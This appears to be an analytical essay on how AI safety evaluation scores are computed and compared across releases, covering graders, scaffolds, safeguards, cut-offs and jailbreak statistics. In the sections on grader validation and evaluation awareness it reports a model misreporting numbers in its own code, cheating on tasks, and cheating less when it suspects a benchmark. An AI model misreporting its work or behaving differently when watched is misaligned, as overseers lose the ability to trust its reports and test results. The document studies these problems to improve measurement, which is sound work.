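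In OpenAI's tests of simulated office work, adding a policy on asking for approval narrowed the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, and also reversed the ranking of Sol and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna. Luna's overall rate of unintended outcomes was 19.7% without the policy, slightly higher than Sol's, and 7.2% with it, slightly lower than Sol's. The policy mainly affected the behaviour it addressed. OpenAI reports that Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions fell from 38.0% to 7.4%, whereas Astra's rate of leaking data barely changed, from 4.3% to 4.5%.

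### Model names that move

As in the GPT-5 card, OpenAI warns in the Astra card that its scores for earlier models "may reflect later versions of those models".

If a model responds safely to 90% of requests at launch and 95% after an update, a successor that scores 96% is 6 points better than the launch version and 1 point better than the updated one. A customer deciding whether to switch wants the 1-point comparison, while the 6-point comparison is closer to what someone studying a year of progress wants. A table that labels its columns only with product names doesn't show which comparison the reader is getting. Printing a snapshot identifier above each column would make this clear, and would also let an outside tester know which version to request, if the company still offers it.

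The new model's own column can also be ambiguous, because developers often run tests before training has finished. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) reports misuse and honesty tests run on the final version, but tests of dangerous capabilities run on a "near-release" one. xAI ran all its tests of Grok 4 Fast on a "near-final" version. The remaining changes may have been trivial, but readers have no way to check.

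Outside testers also risk receiving a different model from the one they requested. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, discarded 2,000 responses labelled Gemini 3 Pro because the older Gemini 2.5 Pro had produced them. Testers should record the model name returned with each response as well as the one they requested. The company serving the model can affect results even when it serves the right model. In the same study, the scoring program couldn't read 3.0% of Gemini's multiple-choice answers obtained through the reseller OpenRouter, compared with 0.6% through each of Google's two services.

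### Reasoning, randomness and length

Reasoning can improve or worsen a model's safety scores. It made Grok 4 Fast more honest, but xAI found that Grok 4.1 carried out 14% of the malicious tasks in AgentHarm with reasoning on and 4% with it off. OpenAI reports several of Astra's alignment results at maximum reasoning effort, and those rates may not hold for customers who use a lower setting. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) states the effort level, usually "high", beside its scores, so readers can tell which setting produced them.

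Randomness affects safety scores most on requests near the edge of what a model will answer. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested four open models on the same 876 harmful prompts, varying the random seed and temperature, and found their refusals inconsistent. The score therefore depends on the number of responses per request, as it does with repeated jailbreak attempts. A tester who counts any failure among five responses will usually report a lower safety score than one who counts only the first response.

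Sometimes testers can't control these settings. Gringras set the temperature to zero, which makes a model nearly always choose the most likely next token, but this option wasn't available for GPT-5.2. The record should then show that the setting was unavailable, so that nobody assumes it was zero.

Token limits can affect safety scores, though they are easy to overlook. A reasoning model can use up its tokens before it writes any answer. Gringras planned to allow 1,024 tokens for direct answers and 2,048 for answers through a scaffold, but a configuration error applied the 1,024 limit to both. Of the 625 empty responses that the study excluded, 519 had reached the limit. An empty response is harmless when the user has requested a weapon but unhelpful when the user is in crisis, so whether it counts as safe depends on the test.

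### Tools, scaffolds and turns

Test software could change scores long before AI agents were common. LLaMA 65B, which Meta released in 2023, scored either 63.7 or 48.8 on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the gap to different evaluation harnesses, the programs that send questions to a model and score its answers. The paper proposes a common format for storing such details. MMLU tests knowledge, but safety tests rely on the same kind of software.

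Scaffolds add more software and their own prompts. Gringras tested six models on largely the same items, first directly and then through three scaffolds, and analysed 60,112 responses. The items covered social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and whether models refuse the right requests. The ReAct scaffold let the model alternate between reasoning and using simple tools such as a calculator. The multi-agent scaffold had a second copy of the model criticise the answer before any revision. The map-reduce scaffold split each question into smaller ones, had the model answer them separately and combined the results.

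| Set-up | Safe responses, all four tests | Truthfulness test only |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 75.9% | 83.5% |
| ReAct | 75.1% | 84.4% |
| Multi-agent | 75.0% | 87.6% |
| Map-reduce | 68.6% | 64.2% |

The averages hide opposite effects on different models. Map-reduce barely changed the average score on the sycophancy items, but it lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

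The map-reduce result partly reflects the test's format. Most of the items were multiple-choice, and when the scaffold split them up, the answer options rarely reached the copies of the model working on the parts. In a separate experiment, Gringras gave five models 220 items both with and without answer options. Without options, the score rose from 33.7% to 53.3% on the sycophancy items and from 94.3% to 99.2% on the bias items. A program read the multiple-choice answers while a language model judged the free-form ones, so the gaps reflect the scoring method as well as the format and don't show that options make models behave worse. They do show that using the same questions isn't enough to make two scores comparable.

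A scaffold that gave the model more to do might have had a larger effect than ReAct, which had only a small one. ReAct called the model again only after the model used a tool, and only 3,517 of the 14,441 runs with the relevant logs contained a tool call. In the other runs, about three quarters of the total, it did little beyond adding instructions. Gringras built the test software mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models under test. Leaving that model out reduces the map-reduce drop from 7.3 points to 5.6, so the main finding still holds.

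xAI has published two different scores for Grok 4.5 on CyberGym, a test of reproducing known software flaws. It reported 80.4% in the *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026), published in July, and 79.0% in the August card for Grok 4.6. Both scores are for high reasoning effort without safeguards. In the August card, xAI names its Grok Build software as the scaffold for Grok 4.6, but in the July card it names no scaffold for this test. The scaffold might have changed, or the difference might be chance.

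Access to tools can affect a model's score. Grok 4 scored 60% on a virology troubleshooting test through the API and 71% in the web product. xAI doesn't explain the gap, but it says in the model card for Grok Code Fast 1 that it expects a model with tools, "particularly search", to outperform the API alone. The higher figure is the better basis for estimating how much the model could help a would-be attacker.

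A scaffold can also make a test impossible to run. xAI gives no MASK score for Grok 4.20's multi-agent mode because the test replaces the system prompt, which interferes with the instructions each agent needs.

The number of turns in a conversation affects how difficult a test is. xAI reports that Grok 4.6 gave disallowed help in 0.04% of its standard jailbreak tests and in 1.0% of its long ones, which include attacks spread over many messages. The attacks also differ in other ways, so length may not explain the whole gap. xAI doesn't state how many turns the long attacks lasted. It does state a limit for MakeMeSay, a game in which one model has 15 turns to trick another into saying a codeword.

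### Testing with safeguards on or off

Developers add protections around their models, such as filters that block requests about biological weapons, and a test can include these or leave them out. OpenAI ran its main harmful-request tests on GPT-6 Astra without system-level safeguards, to check that the model's "underlying behavior" was good enough. It ran its tests for users under 18 with the protections for that age group turned on.

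A test of the bare model measures the effect of its training, and therefore how safe it would be if a filter failed, while a test of the product with its filter measures what users would receive. A new version can improve on the first test and get worse on the second. Suppose an old model gives 8 unsafe answers per hundred requests and its filter catches 6, so users see 2. If a new model gives 4 and its filter catches 1, users see 3, so the product is more dangerous even though the model is safer.

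Multiplying the model's failure rate by the filter's gives the product's score only if the two fail independently. They may well fail together, because a disguise that gets a request past the model can also get it past the filter. For Grok 4.1, xAI found that its input filter missed 3% of requests for restricted biology knowledge, but 20% when the requests included a prompt injection. Testing the whole system avoids the assumption of independence. The most useful approach is to run the same items on the model alone and on the whole system. OpenAI did this with its difficult conversations about self-harm and violence, testing Astra alone and then with "safety context", a safeguard that combines warning signs from several conversations.

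Developers usually switch safeguards off when they test for dangerous capabilities, because a refusal would hide what the model can do. xAI explains in the Grok 4.5 card that it reports capability and safeguard behaviour separately for this reason. Grok 4.6 scored 79.7% on CyberGym without safeguards. With safeguards on, it complied with 6.9% of the requests it should have refused in HackerBench, an internal xAI test. The two tests use different items, so the gap between the scores doesn't measure how much the safeguards help.

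Release documents also need to define "safeguards". In the card for Grok Code Fast 1, xAI says that "all evaluations" include its safety text in the system prompt, but also that it removed safeguards when testing dangerous capabilities. If the safety text stayed in for those tests, the model may have refused some questions and scored lower than it could have, and xAI cites those low scores as a reason to consider the model low-risk.

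Developers sometimes make a claim about a safeguard without reporting a score for it. In the Grok 4.20 card, xAI writes that its input filter blocks almost all direct requests for restricted chemical and biological knowledge, but the card has no results for the filter. xAI made the same claim in the earlier Grok 4.1 card and supported it with a table.

Outside testers often can't choose which safeguards are on, because they can reach a model only through a company's service. Weidener and colleagues found that 99.8% of the outright refusals from Anthropic's models carried the same reason code. A filter in front of the model could have produced some of the refusals, so they treat their scores as describing Anthropic's API as a whole. Even when a developer arranges the test, readers may not know whether the models being compared had the same safeguards. OpenAI reports that Gray Swan's prompt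 injections had an estimated 8.5% chance of succeeding against Astra within 15 attempts, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It describes the tested version of Astra as "safeguards-enabled" but doesn't say whether Sol's safeguards were on, so part of the improvement could come from the safeguards.

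## Graders and the calculation of the headline figure

A model's score depends on who judges its responses and by what standard. Before releasing GPT-5, OpenAI hired 19 people with doctorates in biology to look for jailbreaks that would get information about biological weapons from the API. They submitted 46 reports. Most included some forbidden content, but OpenAI found specific and practically useful information in only 3. The same conversations would therefore count as at least 24 successful attacks if the grader counted any forbidden content, but only 3 if it required practical help.

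### From response to verdict

The best-documented grader in the GPT-5 card checks factual accuracy on public questions. The questions come from LongFact, which asks for detailed answers about people, places or concepts, and FActScore, which asks for biographies. OpenAI uses its older model o3 as the grader, and each response goes through four steps:

1. o3 reads the question and the response and lists the relevant factual claims, leaving out fiction and repetition.
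2. A second instance of o3 receives the claims in groups of ten and looks for evidence, with up to three web searches per claim.
3. It marks each claim true, false or unsure, in a fixed format that a program can read.
4. OpenAI calculates the share of claims that are wrong.

The printed prompts specify many small details that could change the score. For example, the first step may distort a claim while rewording it, so OpenAI tells the grader not to count an error if the response itself was right.

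The release documents don't specify how "unsure" verdicts count toward the error rate. For example, if the grader, o3, marks 80 claims true, 5 false and 15 unsure, the error rate is 5% when unsure claims count as correct, 5.9% when OpenAI excludes them, and 20% when they count as errors.

The same problem arises when the tested model declines to answer. SimpleQA is a set of about four thousand short factual questions, and OpenAI reports two rates for it, accuracy and hallucination. OpenAI describes the test as measuring accuracy "for attempted answers", but the two rates add up to less than 100%, so the denominator must be all the questions. The last two columns below are calculated from the first two, assuming the model didn't answer the remaining questions.

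| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Wrong, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 55% | 40% | 5% | 42% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 54% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 76% |

The mini model has a lower published hallucination rate than the full-sized one, but a larger share of the answers it gives are wrong. Which rate matters more depends on whether a user prefers no answer to a wrong one.

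Graders can also fail to produce a usable verdict. OpenAI marked a multiple-choice exam in 13 languages with a program that searched each response for a translation of the word "Answer", but OpenAI doesn't state what happened when the program found none. A language-model grader may return unreadable output or refuse to discuss harmful material. The tester then has to run the grader again, drop the response or assign a default verdict, and each choice can change the score.

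Some graders compare two responses instead of judging one. OpenAI had 25 people with backgrounds in defence, intelligence and policing try to plan violent attacks with gpt-5-thinking and o3 side by side, without knowing which was which. They rated gpt-5-thinking safer 65.1% of the time. This is good evidence about which model is safer, but not about whether either is safe enough to meet a fixed standard. In a similar comparison on biological weapons, gpt-5-thinking won 60.0% of the time. OpenAI also had red-teamers try to extract as much as they could from each model and score the result against ten rubrics. The two models' scores were "relatively similar", with o3 often disclosing slightly more.

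### Three graders in one card

The GPT-5 card is useful for comparing levels of disclosure because OpenAI documents three graders in it to very different standards.

| | Factuality, public questions | Factuality, real conversations | Disallowed content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader | o3 with web search | A language model with web access, not named | "LLM-based grading models" |
| Instructions | Printed in full | Find major and minor errors; prompt not printed | Apply "relevant OpenAI policy"; prompt not printed |
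| Test items | Public | Private | Private |
| Agreement with people | Not stated | 75% | Not stated |

As long as o3 remains available and unchanged, an outsider can largely repeat the test on public questions. They can put the questions to a model, pass the responses to o3 with the printed prompts, and compare the error rate with OpenAI's. They can also criticise design choices, such as having o3 grade its own answers. Any leniency towards itself would have made o3 look better, so it can't explain OpenAI's finding that o3 made over five times as many errors as gpt-5-thinking.

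An outsider can't repeat the test on real conversations, but the agreement figure gives them some idea of how much to trust the grader.

For disallowed content, OpenAI reports "not_unsafe", the share of responses that did not break the relevant policy. On its safety evaluations hub, OpenAI says the standard also includes its Model Spec, a public document about how its models should behave. A reader can use the public rules to form a view about a particular response, but a grader needs more detailed instructions, such as how specific a description of an explosive has to be before it counts as unsafe. Without those instructions, an outsider can't confidently reproduce even one verdict.

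A failure rate based on pass-or-fail verdicts also doesn't show how severe the failures were. gpt-5-main did significantly worse than GPT-4o in a category of exploitative sexual content. OpenAI's researchers read the responses and found that the violations were of low severity, but readers know this only because OpenAI added a sentence about it. Anthropic's advice to testers, *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), includes the severity of the harm in its definition of what a safety evaluation measures.

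### Checking a grader against people

To validate the grader for real conversations, OpenAI had people independently assess claims the grader had extracted. They agreed with the grader on 75% of the claims.

Whether 75% agreement is good depends on how many of the claims were true. If the grader and the humans each marked 85% of claims as true, independently of each other, they would still agree 74.5% of the time (0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15). If each marked half the claims as true, chance alone would produce only 50% agreement, and 75% would be well above chance. OpenAI doesn't give the four counts needed to work this out: claims both marked true, claims both marked false, claims only the grader marked true, and claims only the humans marked true.

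OpenAI inspected the disagreements by hand and reports that the grader tended to catch real errors that the humans had missed. This is plausible, since checking facts is tedious and the grader could search the web. But inspecting disagreements can't reveal errors that the grader and the humans both missed, or claims that the grader never extracted.

Human checkers can also err in the tested model's favour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a tester describes skimming runs that an automated grader had marked as cheating. Claude Fable 5.2's account of its work was so convincing that the grader seemed to have a bug. A closer look showed that the grader was right and the model had misreported the numbers in its own code. If the tester had "corrected" the grader after the first reading, the cheating rate would have fallen and the agreement between grader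 and human would have risen.

OpenAI says it validated some graders but doesn't report the results. For example, it used an early version of its o1 model to grade long answers about biological threats and checked the grader's agreement with "a trusted biosecurity expert". It also adjusted the rubric in response to the expert's feedback, so a fair check would need answers that weren't used to adjust it.

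A grader's overall agreement rate is less useful than separate error rates for missed failures and false alarms. OpenAI reports figures close to these for a monitor that reads a model's reasoning and flags deception. On an internal dataset, the monitor had a precision of 81% (the share of flagged responses that were deceptive) and a recall of 84% (the share of deceptive responses that it flagged). In conversations representative of real use, it flagged about 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of gpt-5-thinking's.

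If both figures also held for real conversations, the true rate of deception would be the flagged rate × 0.81 / 0.84, which is about 4.6% for o3 and 2.0% for gpt-5-thinking. But precision usually falls when deception is rare, because there are more honest responses to flag by mistake. Suppose the monitor catches 84% of deceptive responses and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. The true rate p then satisfies

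**flagged rate = 0.84p + 0.01(1 − p)**

This gives 4.6% for o3 and 1.3% for gpt-5-thinking, which would be about a 3.5-fold improvement, compared with 2.3-fold in the flagged rates. False alarms add roughly the same amount to both models' rates, which makes the models look more alike than they are. A grader's mistakes can therefore make a developer's progress seem smaller than it is, as well as larger.

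### How a cut-off shapes the headline

Many graders give a numerical score, and the tester chooses the threshold at which it counts as a failure. This step can remove a lot of information, as it does in Anthropic's measure of evaluation awareness, a model's tendency to recognise that it is being tested.

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Claude Mythos 5.2's transcripts in Anthropic's automated behavioural audit scored 6 or higher for evaluation awareness, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Claude Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Claude Opus 5, all earlier models. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviews each transcript, and a judge then rates it from 1 to 10. A score of 1 means the investigator found no sign of awareness. Scores from 2 to 5 mean the evidence was weak, or the model was aware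 but the awareness was not connected to anything it did. A score of 6 or higher means the awareness was connected to a concrete choice.

The 43% figure is the share of transcripts in which, according to the judge, awareness of the test affected what the model did. Readers can easily mistake it for the share in which the model noticed the test, which could be anywhere from 43% to 100%.

The cut-off of 6 has a clear meaning on this scale, but the result still depends on how the judge scores borderline cases. Suppose that 43 of 100 transcripts scored 6 or above, including 14 that scored exactly 6, and that another 15 scored exactly 5. The headline figure would be 43%, but a cut-off of 5 would make it 58% and a cut-off of 7 would make it 29%. A judge who was one point more generous or more severe would have the same effect. The full distribution of scores would show readers how many transcripts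 are near the cut-off.

cheema makes two criticisms of the card. The first is that confusing wording and incomplete results make it unclear how common evaluation awareness is. The card's definition of the scale supports this, because the band from 2 to 5 combines transcripts where the evidence was weak with transcripts where the model was aware but didn't act on it. No cut-off can separate the two.

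The second criticism is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The 43% gives some indication of how often behaviour changed, but not whether it improved or worsened, because either change would score 6 or more. A model that suspects a test might behave better than usual, or it might treat the harm as unreal and behave worse. Readers need to know which, because better behaviour would make the model's other safety scores too flattering and worse behaviour would make them too harsh.

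Experiments on other models suggest that neither direction is a safe assumption. peralice added one line to a task that tempts models to cheat, stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. This is a single task, and peralice calls the results very tentative. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, by Hsu and Arnesen at OpenAI (2026), compared six models' decisions in safety tests with similar decisions in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's correct objective moved its success rate substantially in one direction, and telling it an incorrect objective moved the rate substantially in the other.

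Comparing awareness figures across releases also requires checking the cut-off. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic found that this earlier model privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts, whether or not this affected its choices. The figures don't show that awareness rose from 29% to 43%, because the 43% figure uses a stricter definition. Anthropic had also introduced new, more detailed measurements in the meantime, with Claude Mythos 5.

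### When the grader changes: the Perspective service

A score can change long after a test if the grader belongs to someone else. Perspective, a service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, rates how toxic a piece of text is on a scale from 0 to 1. For years researchers used it as a standard grader for language models. They gave a model the opening of a sentence from a dataset called RealToxicityPrompts, let it continue, and sent the continuation to Perspective. Anything above 0.5 counted as toxic. (Even this cut-off had two versions. The paper that introduced the dataset defined toxic text as 0.5 or higher, but its code required more than 0.5.)

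Jigsaw retrained Perspective from time to time, often without telling users. To measure the effect, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, rescored a dataset of text openings that the service had scored before September 2020. The number scored as toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676 in February 2023, although the text was the same. The paper describes this as a 49% fall, but the two counts give 46%.

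Pozzobon and colleagues then rescored the responses of 37 models on HELM, a public leaderboard run from Stanford. The share of toxic responses changed for 13 models, and 24 models changed rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 had the largest change, with its toxic share falling from 10.7% to 9.0% and its rank moving from 35th to 23rd. Another OpenAI model, text-davinci-002, dropped three ranks even though its score stayed the same to three decimal places. HELM had been running for only about six months, but it had scored each model when the model was added, so those added earlier were scored by an older version of the grader.

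The effect was large enough to mislead research on making models safer. The average worst-case toxicity for UDDIA, a method of reducing toxicity, fell from 33.2% to 23.6% on rescoring only months after publication. The UDDIA paper had compared the method with results copied from earlier papers. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all the methods at once, UDDIA looked more toxic relative to the others than it had before.

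They recommend that researchers publish the models' responses and the date of scoring, and always rescore old responses before comparing them with new ones. For leaderboards, they suggest running a fixed control set of text through the grader each time a new model is added. If the control scores change, the grader has changed. A developer that uses a language model as a grader could do the same with a few hundred stored responses, and could publish the control scores even if the responses had to stay private.

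Perspective will run until December 31, 2026, and users will get no direct help moving to another tool, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) treat the closure as a lesson for the field's measurement infrastructure. Once Perspective closes, researchers who kept their models' responses can grade them again with a different tool, but nobody will be able to score a new model on the old scale. The same will happen with o3, or any other hosted model used as a grader, if the company withdraws it. A grader with public weights avoids this problem because anyone can keep a copy.

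### From verdicts to one number

The simplest way to combine verdicts is to average them. There are several alternatives for jailbreak tests, where testers try many attacks on each request. Suppose a tester tries each of 20 jailbreaks on each of 100 harmful requests, which gives 2,000 responses. No jailbreak works for 60 of the requests, exactly one works for 30, and three work for the other 10, so 60 responses are unsafe. The most effective jailbreak accounts for 20 of them.

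| Method | Unsafe | Safety score |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all responses | 60 of 2,000 | 97% |
| Most effective single jailbreak | 20 of 100 | 80% |
| Two most effective jailbreaks for each request | 50 of 200 | 75% |
| Request passes only if every jailbreak fails | 40 of 100 | 60% |

All the rows are calculated from the same responses. The average is suited to measuring the risk from typical attackers, who pick a method at random, while the last row is closer to the risk from a patient attacker who tries every method. The third row uses the top-10% rule from OpenAI's safety evaluations hub, which OpenAI calls goodness@0.1 and which covers two jailbreaks per request in a collection of 20. If the tester added 20 useless jailbreaks, the average would rise to 98.5% and the last row would stay at 60%. Goodness@0.1 would also rise, because it would cover four jailbreaks per request, including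 some that never work.

Repeated attempts raise a similar issue. If a model fails with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that it never fails in n attempts is

**(1 − p)ⁿ**

If a model has a 1% chance of failing on each attempt, its chance of withstanding 100 independent attempts is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The attacker therefore has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once against a model that most people would call 99% safe. Cutting the failure chance to 0.1% lowers the attacker's chance to about 10%, but 1,000 attempts would raise it back to 63%.

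A metric's name may not show how many responses were generated for each prompt. "Toxicity probability", for example, is the chance that at least one of several responses is toxic. According to Pozzobon and colleagues, the original version used 25 responses per prompt, while HELM generated five. A model with a 1% chance of a toxic response each time would score about 22% on the original version and 5% on HELM's.

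In a red-teaming contest on Gray Swan's platform, participants made 28,367 attempts to get answers about biological weapons from gpt-5-thinking and submitted 277 high-quality jailbreak reports. OpenAI gives the success rate as 0.98%, which is almost exactly 1%. The formula suggests that at least one of 100 attempts would succeed about 63% of the time.

That calculation assumes that each attempt is independent, which is doubtful here. OpenAI sorted the 277 reports into only six distinct kinds of jailbreak, and someone who has found one that works can reuse it, while others may keep failing. In an extreme case, 1% of attackers always succeed and 99% never do. The average success rate is still 1%, but a randomly chosen attacker would also have only a 1% chance of succeeding in 100 attempts. The calculation could also understate the risk, because attackers learn from their failures and share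 what works, so later attempts may succeed more often than the average. To measure the success rate over 100 attempts, a tester has to let each attacker make 100 attempts and report the share who succeeded.

### What a confidence interval leaves out

Developers often print a 95% confidence interval next to a score. It shows how far the score could plausibly have moved by chance. For the simplest case, n independent verdicts with a share p of passes, the margin on either side is about

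**1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)**

A score of 95% on 1,000 responses has a margin of error of about 1.4 points. Anthropic says that Claude Opus 5.5's election integrity results were slightly lower than Claude Opus 5's but "within the margin of error", which means that chance could explain the difference. There could also be a real decline that is too small for the test to detect.

The interval reflects only the sources of random variation included in its calculation. For tests of dangerous capabilities, OpenAI uses a bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the recorded attempts at each problem, recalculates the score, and gives the range that contains most of the results. OpenAI warns that this captures the randomness in a model's attempts at the same problems but not all of the variation between problems, so the interval can be too narrow.

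The gap can be very large. Suppose a test has ten problems, and a model always solves five of them and never solves the other five. The score is exactly 50% every time the program redraws the attempts, so the interval has no width. But if the ten problems represent a wider class of tasks, another ten might easily have included three or seven that the model could solve. The simple formula, with n equal to ten, gives a margin of 31 points, and running each problem a thousand more times wouldn't reduce it.

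Results near 0% or 100% cause the same problem, as OpenAI also notes. After the Gray Swan contest, the company reviewed 60 jailbreak examples. Two were grading rubric errors, and OpenAI concluded that its generation monitor, a filter on the model's output, would have blocked the other 58. A bootstrap on 58 successes out of 58 would give an interval from 100% to 100%, but a monitor that missed 5% of such jailbreaks would have about a one-in-twenty chance of catching all 58 (0.95⁵⁸ ≈ 5%). Since OpenAI picked ten examples from each of six kinds of jailbreak, the true catch rate in the contest also depends on how common each kind was.

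When people grade responses, the interval around the result needs to account for differences between graders. In the comparison on violent attacks, the interval around 65.1% runs from 63.7% to 66.5%. By the simple formula, it would take about 4,450 independent ratings to get an interval that narrow, but only 25 people took part. A few graders with unusual views about what makes a response dangerous could each have affected many ratings. OpenAI says it normalized the ratings by conversation and by user, which may partly correct for this, but it doesn't explain how it calculated the interval.

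More data doesn't correct a biased grader. In the deception example, where the monitor wrongly flagged 1% of honest responses, ten million conversations would produce a very narrow interval around 2.1%, but the true rate would still be 1.3%. A developer can account for this error by having people grade a random sample of the responses and including the uncertainty in the grader's two error rates in the final margin. The interval would be wider, but it would come much closer to covering the true rate.

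## How tests have changed between releases

A score and its margin of error apply to one version of a test, and developers revise their tests often. OpenAI's main set of difficult safety conversations, the Production Benchmarks, had 13 categories in the November 2025 card for GPT-5.1, 11 in the December card for GPT-5.2, and 8 in the March *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026). To judge whether models are getting safer, readers have to work out how much of each change in score comes from the model and how much from the test.

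When a safety test changes between releases, how hard it is to compare the models depends on what the developer publishes. If the developer announces the change and re-runs an earlier model on the new test, readers can compare the two models directly. If it announces the change but re-runs nothing, readers know not to compare the new scores with the old ones, but they have no other comparison to use. If it announces nothing, readers will probably mistake the effect of the changed test for a difference between the models.

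### Why developers replace tests

The most common reason for changing a test is saturation: models score so close to 100% that the test can hardly separate them. Suppose a new model fails half as often as its predecessor. If the failure rates are 0.5% and 0.25%, a tester needs about 9,400 requests per model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If a harder test gives failure rates of 20% and 10%, about 200 requests per model are enough. OpenAI gave saturation as its reason for introducing the Production Benchmarks and, in the GPT-6 Astra card, for dropping two older prompt injection tests.

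Some tests turn out to be faulty. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026), GPT-5.5 scored 0.868 on hateful content, down from 0.943 for GPT-5.4. OpenAI found that requests to translate hateful text had caused the low score, although its policies allow such translations. The previous December, it had found a similar problem in a test of self-harm requests that include images. The grader was marking acceptable answers as unsafe, and OpenAI promised to fix this later. If it had left either test unchanged, OpenAI would have been publishing scores it knew to be wrong.

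OpenAI has also changed tests because they overlapped or because attackers improved. In April, it dropped two image tests because other tests covered the same harms, and in May, in the *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), it merged its tests for hate and harassment. Before releasing GPT-5.4, OpenAI replaced its StrongREJECT-based jailbreak test with conversations in which the attacker probes the model and adapts over several messages. It is still changing that test, and in the May card it calls the results "directional rather than definitive".

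OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (February 2026) lists in one place the changes OpenAI has made to one group of tests. The company introduced a simulated network for hacking tests in April 2025, removed trivial tasks from its set of hacking puzzles that July, and added scenarios to the network test in August, in November and again for this card. A reader who sees that a model solved a larger share of the scenarios than a model from the previous spring can therefore tell that the two were tested on different sets of scenarios. Few cards include a list like this, though it takes only a paragraph.

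### What a re-run baseline adds

An invented example shows why the old model has to take the new test.

| | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 98 | 85 |
| Successor | – | 90 |

On the new test, which both models took, the successor scored 90 and the old model 85. The successor appears 8 points worse in the scores that the company published at each launch, 98 and 90, because the old model's 98 came from an easier test. The successor's failure rate on the new test is a third lower than the old model's, at 10% compared with 15%, whereas the launch scores would imply a fivefold increase, from 2% to 10%.

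Readers need the re-run even if they know how much harder the new test is. A harder test lowers some models' scores more than others', so no fixed conversion exists. For example, adding 13 points to the successor's 90 would give an impossible score of 103.

Re-running a test on the same requests also makes small improvements easier to detect. In the May card, OpenAI marks significant changes using McNemar's test, which uses only the requests that one model passes and the other fails. Suppose two models answer the same 200 requests. Both pass 180 and both fail 5, the new model alone passes 12, and the old model alone passes 3. The new model scores 96% and the old one 91.5%. If the models were equally safe, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 3 would occur about 3.5% of the time. A test that treated the scores as coming from two separate sets of requests would put the chance of such a gap at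 about 6%, so the difference would not be significant at the 5% level.

A change in how OpenAI implemented HealthBench reversed the order of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), published in March, gave GPT-5.4 a score of 62.6%. In April, OpenAI used an "updated implementation" of the test, and GPT-5.5 scored 58.4% before any adjustment for length. OpenAI said it had also recomputed the older scores, which lowered GPT-5.4's to 55.7%. GPT-5.5's score is therefore 2.7 points above GPT-5.4's recomputed score, though 4.2 points below the one first published.

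The new implementation explains only part of GPT-5.4's drop. Its answers averaged 3,311 characters in March and 2,275 in April, and HealthBench tends to reward long answers. At OpenAI's rate of 2.99 points per 500 characters, the shorter answers alone would account for about 6.2 of the 6.9 points lost. GPT-5.2's answers hardly changed in length, so OpenAI probably didn't start counting characters differently. More likely, it tested a later version of GPT-5.4 or used different settings. Applying the length adjustment to GPT-5.4's launch score gives roughly 54.8, still below GPT-5.5's adjusted 56.5, so the improvement is probably real. However, the re-run baseline comes from the GPT-5.4 tested in April, which may not be the version OpenAI launched.

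Running two models through the same method can make them comparable even when their published figures are not. In April, OpenAI used past ChatGPT conversations to estimate that about 0.056% of GPT-5.5's outputs might violate its harassment policy. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, gives an estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol of 8.6 per 100,000, or 0.0086%, which is 85% lower. However, OpenAI had made "significant changes" to the estimation method in between, and it states that the April figures aren't comparable. When it ran both models through the new method, it found no significant difference in harassment. The only significant differences were a 40% rise in disallowed sexual content and a fall of about 40% in poor responses on mental health.

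OpenAI's April figure was a forecast of how GPT-5.5 would behave in real use. By July the company had the traffic to check it, but concluded that a fair check was infeasible because the method had changed.

### How to detect an unannounced change

Later cards often include scores for earlier models, so a reader can look for unannounced changes without any access to the test:

1. Find an earlier model's score at launch and the score that a later card gives it under the same label. Labels drift, so check that the category is the same one.
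2. Ask whether chance could explain the difference. On 100 requests, a score of 84% has a margin of about 7 points.
3. Look for a notice in the later card and in any card between the two.
4. Rule out a change in the model. A dated version is the best evidence, since a product's name can cover several snapshots.
5. Rule out a change in the run settings, such as reasoning effort.

The HealthBench scores published for GPT-5.2 Instant don't establish whether the model or the test changed between releases. The model scored 47.6% in December and 55.4% in March, and OpenAI announced no change to the test in that time. GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 63.3% in both months. A new grader would probably have changed both models' scores, so the Instant model itself may have changed. But OpenAI may have copied the Thinking model's score from the December card, in which case the matching scores are not evidence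 that the grader stayed the same.

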